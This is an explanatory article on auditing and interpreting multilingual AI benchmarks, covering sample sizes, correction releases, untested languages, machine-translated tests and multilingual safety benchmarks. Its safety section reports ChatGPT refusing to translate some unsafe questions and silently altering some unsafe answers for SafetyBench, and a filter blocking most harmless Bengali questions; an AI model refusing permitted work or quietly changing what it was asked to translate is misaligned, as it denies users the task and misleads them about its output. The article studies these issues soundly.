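For Twi, 27 of the 50 sentences were correct, so p̂ is 0.54 and the interval runs from 40% to 67%. The translation could be mostly bad or two thirds good. For Jinghpaw, only one of the 50 sentences was correct and the interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%, so a small sample is enough to identify a very bad translation.

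To estimate a share near 54% to within a margin h, an auditor needs to check about z²p̂(1 − p̂)/h² sentences. If the set is small, fewer are needed because the sample makes up a large part of it.

| Margin | Sentences needed, very large set | Sentences needed, FLORES+ dev (997) |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 88 |
| ±5 points | 382 | 277 |
| ±3 points | 1,061 | 515 |
| ±2 points | 2,386 | 704 |

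In a large set, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many sentences. For a margin of ±3 points, an auditor would have to read more than half of dev, so it is better to read and correct all of it.

The formula assumes a random sample, which would have taken the same effort to draw, but Taguchi and colleagues took the first 50 sentences. FLORES has on average 3.6 sentences per article, so these come from only about 14 articles. If one sentence in an article about motor racing is badly translated, the next probably is too. If the correlation between sentences from the same article is a modest 0.2, the 50 contain about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 37–70%. Even the wider interval doesn't account for the possibility that a different translator did the later part of the file.

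A random sample and a list of flagged items serve different purposes. The flagged items are the quickest way to find errors to correct, but they give a greatly exaggerated error rate. The random sample gives a fair estimate but turns up few errors. Dawar and colleagues combined them by weighting each part by its size. In Hindi, the metric flagged 2.8% of the translations:

$$0.028 \times 37.9\% + 0.972 \times 4.0\% = 5.0\%$$

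### Releasing a correction

A corrected set needs a new version number, and the old version should stay available because published scores refer to it. *XHotpotQA* plans two releases. One corrects everything except cosmetic errors, and the other keeps the faulty items and flags them so that others can reproduce earlier results. *SEATauBench* leaves the translations from its completed experiments unchanged and keeps reviewers' proposals as notes for a possible later release. Users of a set can help by naming the version they examined. Taguchi and colleagues name FLORES+ 2.0 of November 2024, so a reader can tell which text their counts describe.

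Each changed item should carry a record of where it came from. The EU20 team kept every item traceable to its English original and logged all edits. The record should also state who made each change and why, so that a later user can, for example, undo loanword replacements but keep corrected mistranslations. If a translation engine or language model wrote the new text, the record should name it, since that system may score too high on the item.

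Old systems then need new scores. If a reference or label has changed and the developers saved their systems' outputs, a program only has to score those outputs again. After a change to a question, the model has to answer it again, which may be impossible if the company has withdrawn the model. Researchers should also rerun some unchanged questions to see how many answers change by chance.

Rescoring everything is not always worthwhile. Thellmann and colleagues chose not to rerun all their models on HellaSwag because the leaked examples could change a score by at most 0.08 points. This kind of choice is easy to defend when the team publishes the calculation. For larger changes, running even a few well-known systems on both versions would show readers roughly how far the scores have moved. Old results that nobody can recompute should keep their version number and stay out of rankings on the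 new version.

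## What can results in the tested languages say about the world's other languages?

Correcting the Hausa translations in FLORES+ makes Hausa scores more reliable, but it adds no information about languages that have no test set. A developer who averages scores over 30 languages and calls the result multilingual performance is usually making a claim about other languages too.

Researchers include a language in a benchmark when they can find text in it and people to translate or label that text. Developers need much the same things to build a model that handles the language well. Benchmarks therefore tend to include the languages that models are good at, so their results are likely to overestimate how well models handle other languages.

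### Three averages from the same scores

Suppose a benchmark covers five languages from three families, with these invented results:

| Language | Family | Speakers (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 500 | 90% |
| B | 1 | 100 | 86% |
| C | 1 | 50 | 84% |
| D | 2 | 40 | 60% |
| E | 3 | 10 | 40% |

Suppose there are five more languages, all in family 3, with 5 million speakers each. Nobody has tested the model in these languages, but it would score 30% in each.

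| What counts once | Average over the five tested languages | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each language | 72.0% | 51.0% |
| Each family | 62.2% | 59.4% |
| Each speaker | 86.6% | 84.6% |

The average per speaker hardly changes when the untested languages are included, because they have few speakers. This average suits a company that wants to know how many people its product can serve, although it counts someone who speaks three languages three times. The average per language suits a claim that a model works in most languages, and the benchmark overstates that average by 21 points.

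In general, if a share p of all languages has a test, with average score T, and the untested languages would average U, the benchmark overstates the average over all languages by

$$(1-p)(T-U)$$

*Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) merges the 7,139 entries of Ethnologue, a catalogue of living languages, into 6,420 distinct languages. FLORES-200, with 204 entries, covers about 3% of them. With so small a share tested, the average score on tested languages overstates the average for all languages by nearly the whole difference between the tested and untested averages. Reweighting the tested languages by family or number of speakers can't remove this overstatement, because the untested average is unknown.

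A small random sample of languages would be more useful than a large convenience sample for estimating average accuracy across the world's languages. If accuracy varied between languages with a standard deviation of 20 points, 50 languages chosen at random would give the average to within about 5.5 points. Nobody could test a random sample of all languages, since it would include endangered languages with few speakers and languages without a standard spelling. But a team could sample from a narrower list, such as languages with a written standard, and limit its claims to that list.

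### What 51 benchmarks cover

In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) catalogued 51 multilingual benchmarks for Microsoft Research India. The benchmarks contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the details from the papers, and the team checked them by hand.

The team grouped the languages using a scale from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), which sorts languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. Languages in class 0, the "Left-Behinds", have practically none. Those in class 4, the "Underdogs", have about as much unlabelled text as those in the top class, class 5 (the "Winners"), but less labelled data.

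Although 65% of the 219 languages are in classes 0 and 1, most of these have very few tests. The ten Winners have tests in a median of 14 of the team's 15 task types, while the 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically have tests in one to three. Translation and sentiment or other text classification make up more than half of the testing in class 0. Good results on these tests are evidence that a model can translate or classify text in a language, but much weaker evidence that it can follow instructions or write code in that language.

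According to the audit, 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, so they have no second result to compare with the first. This percentage is uncertain because the paper also gives the number of such languages as 48, which is 22% of 219.

The tested languages are unevenly spread across families too. Indo-European languages make up 38% of them, and the Oceanic branch of the Austronesian family is absent. An earlier survey, *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (2022), found the same concentration on Indo-European languages, although other large families have as many languages or more.

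Uppadhyay and colleagues also found that 56% of dataset-language pairs came from translating English. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, found that 61.4% of benchmarks were not translations. Both figures can be right because Wu and colleagues counted each benchmark once, however many languages it covered. Suppose researchers write six tests from scratch, each in one language, and translate four English tests into ten languages each. Six of the ten tests are original, but 40 of the 46 pairs are translations. Wu and colleagues also excluded test sets for translation tasks.

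A single dataset is a weak basis for a claim if the model saw its questions in training. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models' scores on original and paraphrased questions. They flagged 45.5% of model-language pairs for MGSM and 21.0% for its African version, but only 1.7% for the newer Global MMLU. They warn that the method needs good paraphrases, which are harder to produce in low-resource languages, so a low rate in those languages may only mean that the test works badly.

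Translation test sets now cover far more languages than any other kind of test set. The three in *Omnilingual MT* (2026) include more than 1,600 languages, and 1,318 of the 1,714 varieties have very few resources. Most of these languages probably have only translation scores.

### Four tests in 198 languages

One way to estimate U is to machine-translate a test into languages that lack it. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues did this for 198 languages with Meta's translation model NLLB (*An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, 2025). They translated the sentence pairs of XNLI, along with three other tests. In PAWS-X, a model judges whether two sentences mean the same. In XCOPA, it picks the likelier cause or effect, and in XStoryCloze, the likelier ending of a story. The researchers tested three multilingual models, XLM-R, BLOOMz and AYA-101.

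The study continues *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, a 2024 preprint by the same four researchers (Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues). The models, tests and main results are the same, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

For each model, the team called a language low-resource if it supplied some of the training text but less than 0.1%. They compared the average over the low-resource languages in the original test with the average over all the low-resource languages among the 198. The table gives the difference in percentage points, where a positive number means that the original selection made the model look better:

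| Model | XNLI | XCOPA | XStoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 2.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| BLOOMz | 2.6 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| AYA-101 | −2.0 | 3.0 | −0.9 |

The 2025 paper gives the overstatement as up to 4 points in its introduction and up to 8.7 in its conclusion, but the largest difference in its results is 14.9. The nine differences average 4.2 points, close to the figure in the introduction. The average is about 9 points for BLOOMz and zero for AYA-101, so no single figure describes all the models.

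The large BLOOMz figures probably come from one language, Swahili. BLOOMz's averages for the original low-resource languages are 70.9, 63.0 and 79.4, which match its Swahili scores of 71, 63 and 79 on the same machine-translated tests to the nearest whole number. If so, the comparison is between Swahili and an average over 21 languages. Swahili has an unusually large amount of text for an African language, so it represents the other 20 poorly, as the paper argues. But a different choice of language could have given a very different gap.

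The comparison also leaves out languages absent from a model's training text, which are more than half of the 198 for every model. Including them makes a large difference on XNLI, where XLM-R averaged 80.5% over the languages in the original test and 72.4% over all 196 that the team could use with it.

### How much of the gap comes from the translations?

All the scores in this comparison come from NLLB's translations, so errors would cancel out if they hurt every low-resource language equally, but they probably don't. NLLB's average chrF++ on FLORES-200 was 52.5 for XLM-R's high-resource languages, 46.1 for its low-resource ones and 40.3 for languages absent from XLM-R's training data. NLLB is also likely to be best at translating the low-resource languages that already have a test.

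Rajaee and colleagues checked the translations by comparing models' scores on them with scores on human translations, which differed by about 2.6 points on average. This check was possible only in languages that already had human translations, so it is weak evidence about the others. Even among the languages checked, some differences were much larger than the average. On XCOPA, XLM-R's score dropped from 66% to 58% in Swahili and rose from 49% to 59% in Quechua.

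XCOPA has two options per question, so a model can only guess when the translation has ruined a question, and it will be right half the time. If it gets 70% of the sound questions right, each ruined question lowers its expected number of correct answers by 0.2. For translation errors alone to produce XLM-R's gap of 4.7 points, the share of questions ruined by NLLB would have to be roughly 24 percentage points higher in the added languages than in the original ones. Translations into some languages may be that bad, but a difference that large in the average seems unlikely.

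AYA-101's results also limit how many questions translation errors could have ruined. It averaged 86.4% over its 57 low-resource languages on XStoryCloze, which also has two options per question. Even if AYA-101 got every sound question right, at most 27% of the questions could have been ruined. The selection of languages therefore probably overstates XLM-R's and BLOOMz's performance by a few points, and translation errors probably explain part of that gap. All three models are several generations old, and the gap may be quite different for current ones.

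### Translation scores as a predictor

Translation tests exist in many languages, so a researcher could use a model's translation score in a language to predict how well it does other tasks in that language. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, tested this with 14 models and nine benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they correlated the model's scores for translating from English into each language with its benchmark scores in those languages.

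The main figures are for one model, Phi-4, which the paper treats as representative. Its median Pearson correlation was 0.91 when xCOMET scored the translations, 0.89 with MetricX and 0.87 with SSA-COMET. It was still 0.79 with BLEU, which does not depend on how well a trained model handles the language.

A correlation of 0.9 still leaves a large error when predicting the score for a single language. The typical error is the standard deviation of the benchmark scores multiplied by √(1 − r²). If accuracy varies between languages with a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error is 6.5 points, and the prediction for one language could be 13 points too high or too low. Such a prediction is precise enough to separate languages in which a model is useless from those in which it is strong, but not to choose between two similar models.

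Some of the correlations are probably inflated. The reading passages in Belebele, one of the nine benchmarks, come from FLORES-200, which the team also used to measure translation. If a Jinghpaw passage is garbled, the model loses points twice, once for translating its sentences differently and once for failing to understand it. Two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, are machine translations, so their questions are likely to be worst in the languages that are hard to translate, where Phi-4 also translates badly. Some correlations also rest on only three languages.

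The correlation was weaker for tests less related to translation. The median correlation was 0.72 for MGSM and 0.62 for INCLUDE, a set of questions gathered in 44 languages to test knowledge in local contexts. With a correlation of 0.62, the likely range for one language in the example above would be about 23 points either way.

Issaka and colleagues could measure the relationship between translation scores and benchmark scores only in languages that have both a translation set and a benchmark, at most 115 for Belebele. Applying it to a language with no benchmark and little text assumes that it holds outside the range in which anyone has checked it. The paper proposes translation scores as a first screening, followed by proper tests where needed, and the evidence supports that use. Before extending it to hundreds of languages, researchers could write small benchmarks for ten or twenty of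 the lowest-resource languages and test the prediction on them.

### Translating there and back

Round-trip translation, in which a model back-translates its own output, doesn't need a reference. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sent 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each. They then had Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model, mark the errors in the returned texts. The table shows the percentage of texts that scored at least 80 out of 100 on an MQM scale.

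| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 89.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The South American chain goes from English through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani back to English. Four of its five steps involve Quechua or Guarani. If each of these four steps had the same chance of preserving the text, Gemini 3 Flash would need to succeed about 80% of the time at each one to reach 40% overall. The low final score therefore makes a single translation look worse than it is, and it doesn't show whether the errors came from Quechua or Guarani.

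A high score can be misleading too. A model that wrote Spanish where the chain called for Guarani would lose no points when its text was translated back, just as back-translation missed English text in the Indian database questions. Skorobogat and colleagues accept that a good round trip doesn't guarantee a good intermediate translation. They checked for this with 480 further samples full of idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone, and the models ranked in much the same order as before. But a stable ranking doesn't show that the intermediate Quechua was good. Running a language identifier on each intermediate translation would at least catch text in the wrong language, for languages the identifier covers.

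The paper's strongest argument for the method is a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers. It covers six systems (three models, each with and without reasoning) and seven languages with plenty of text, including Chinese and Spanish. With six systems, 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. This is a good result for such a small comparison, but it provides no evidence about Hausa or Guarani.

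### Questions that belong somewhere else

Translating a test well doesn't make it suitable for the people who speak the language. *Global MMLU* (2024) reports that 28% of the questions in MMLU require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that most of the geography questions are about North America and Europe. Models also ranked differently on the culturally sensitive questions than on the culturally neutral ones. Even if a question about American history is translated perfectly into Yorùbá and labeled correctly, a correct answer is little evidence that the model knows about the things Yorùbá speakers would ask.

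One option is to remove such questions. *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, used GPT-4o to flag culturally sensitive items and dropped them. Human experts flagged far fewer, though they were much more likely to flag an item that GPT-4o had flagged than one it had passed. Dropping the items makes scores fairer to compare between languages. It also removes local knowledge from the test, so the scores reflect a model's general ability in a language more than its usefulness where people speak that language.

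The alternative is to write the test locally. Wu and colleagues compared 30 models' rankings on several Chinese tests with their rankings among Chinese-language users of Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called:

| Chinese test | How it was made | Rank correlation with users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | Chinese exam questions | 0.68 |
| Global MMLU | Translation from English, edited by people | 0.49 |
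| MMLU | Machine translation from English | 0.47 |
| MGSM | Human translation from English | 0.86 |
| ARC | Machine translation from English | 0.82 |

The paper concludes from the first three rows that translation is not enough. The correlations of 0.68 and 0.47 differ in the expected direction, but with 30 models their likely ranges are wide, roughly 0.41 to 0.84 and 0.11 to 0.72. The difference is somewhat more certain than these ranges suggest, because both correlations use the same models and votes. The last two rows are a bigger problem for the argument, because two translated tests agreed with users better than the local one did. This suggests that the subject of a test can matter more than the origin of its questions. The comparison also covers only Chinese.

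How well a test agrees with users' ratings also depends on which models are compared. Among the six closely matched systems that Skorobogat and colleagues tested, the correlation was −0.09 for a translated mathematics test and −0.26 for INCLUDE, whose questions come from local sources. When the models range from weak to strong, almost any test ranks them roughly as users do, because strong models are better at most things.

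Locally written tests also make it harder to compare languages. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that INCLUDE may ask about driving licences in German and about something else in French, so a gap between the two scores could come from the topics. In a competition on detecting hate speech, the best system scored an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, and 0.81 in English. The organizers attributed the higher Bodo score partly to more consistent labels and easier items in the Bodo data.

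Cost is the main obstacle to building local tests. AfriHate, a hate speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. Some tests that count as local are also partly translated. Uppadhyay and colleagues say IrokoBench helps give sub-Saharan Africa the largest share of locally written content, but Issaka and colleagues say it includes adaptations of three well-known benchmarks. If the audit counted those adaptations as local, its figure of 56% for translated data is too low.

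For a language with no tests, a small budget would be well spent on a translated test set and a few hundred locally written questions. The translated set allows rough comparisons with other languages, and the local questions test whether the model can answer questions about things its users care about.

### Safety tests

Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests or recognize harmful text cover low-resource languages less often than tests of ability do. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) found that only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed focus on low-resource languages. Nine of the ten ability benchmarks in the review do, but they chose those ten as examples of good method, so the ten are not typical.

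Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 pairs of a safety dataset and a language in their 51 benchmarks. The true number is higher, since RTP-LX, one of the benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, alone covers 28 languages. Both teams found little safety data for the smallest languages. Of the 23 recent model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined, four included safety results for languages other than English.

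Translation errors make a safety test easier when they remove the harmful part of a question. SafetyBench used ChatGPT to translate its questions between Chinese and English, but ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe questions and altered some unsafe answers. The benchmark switched to Baidu's translator. It also dropped a category on politically sensitive topics because the right answers differed between the two languages.

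An accurate translation of a safety benchmark can also miss harms that matter locally. IndoSafety, written for Indonesia, has seven categories of harm that common English-based schemes lack, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs. Models that looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Eighteen of the 27 benchmarks did not account for dialect or for mixing languages in one sentence.

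Safety results can differ greatly between languages that the same people use. WildGuard, a program that detects harmful text, had an F1 of 78.9 on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.3 on Tamil. Filters can also block harmless text. One kind blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the assumption that attacks look unusual, and it blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali. That filter would have scored very well on a test containing only harmful prompts.

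Mustafa and Wu's ratings of the benchmarks are less certain than these examples. One of them scored all the works on nine qualities, and the other rescored 12 of the works. Their scores matched in 51% of cases, with a kappa of 0.43 overall and only 0.21 on whether the data was locally written. They then tightened the definitions and revised some scores. The count of 7 also depends on what "low-resource" means. Some benchmarks include Bengali, which has about 230 million native speakers, and a stricter definition would lower the count.
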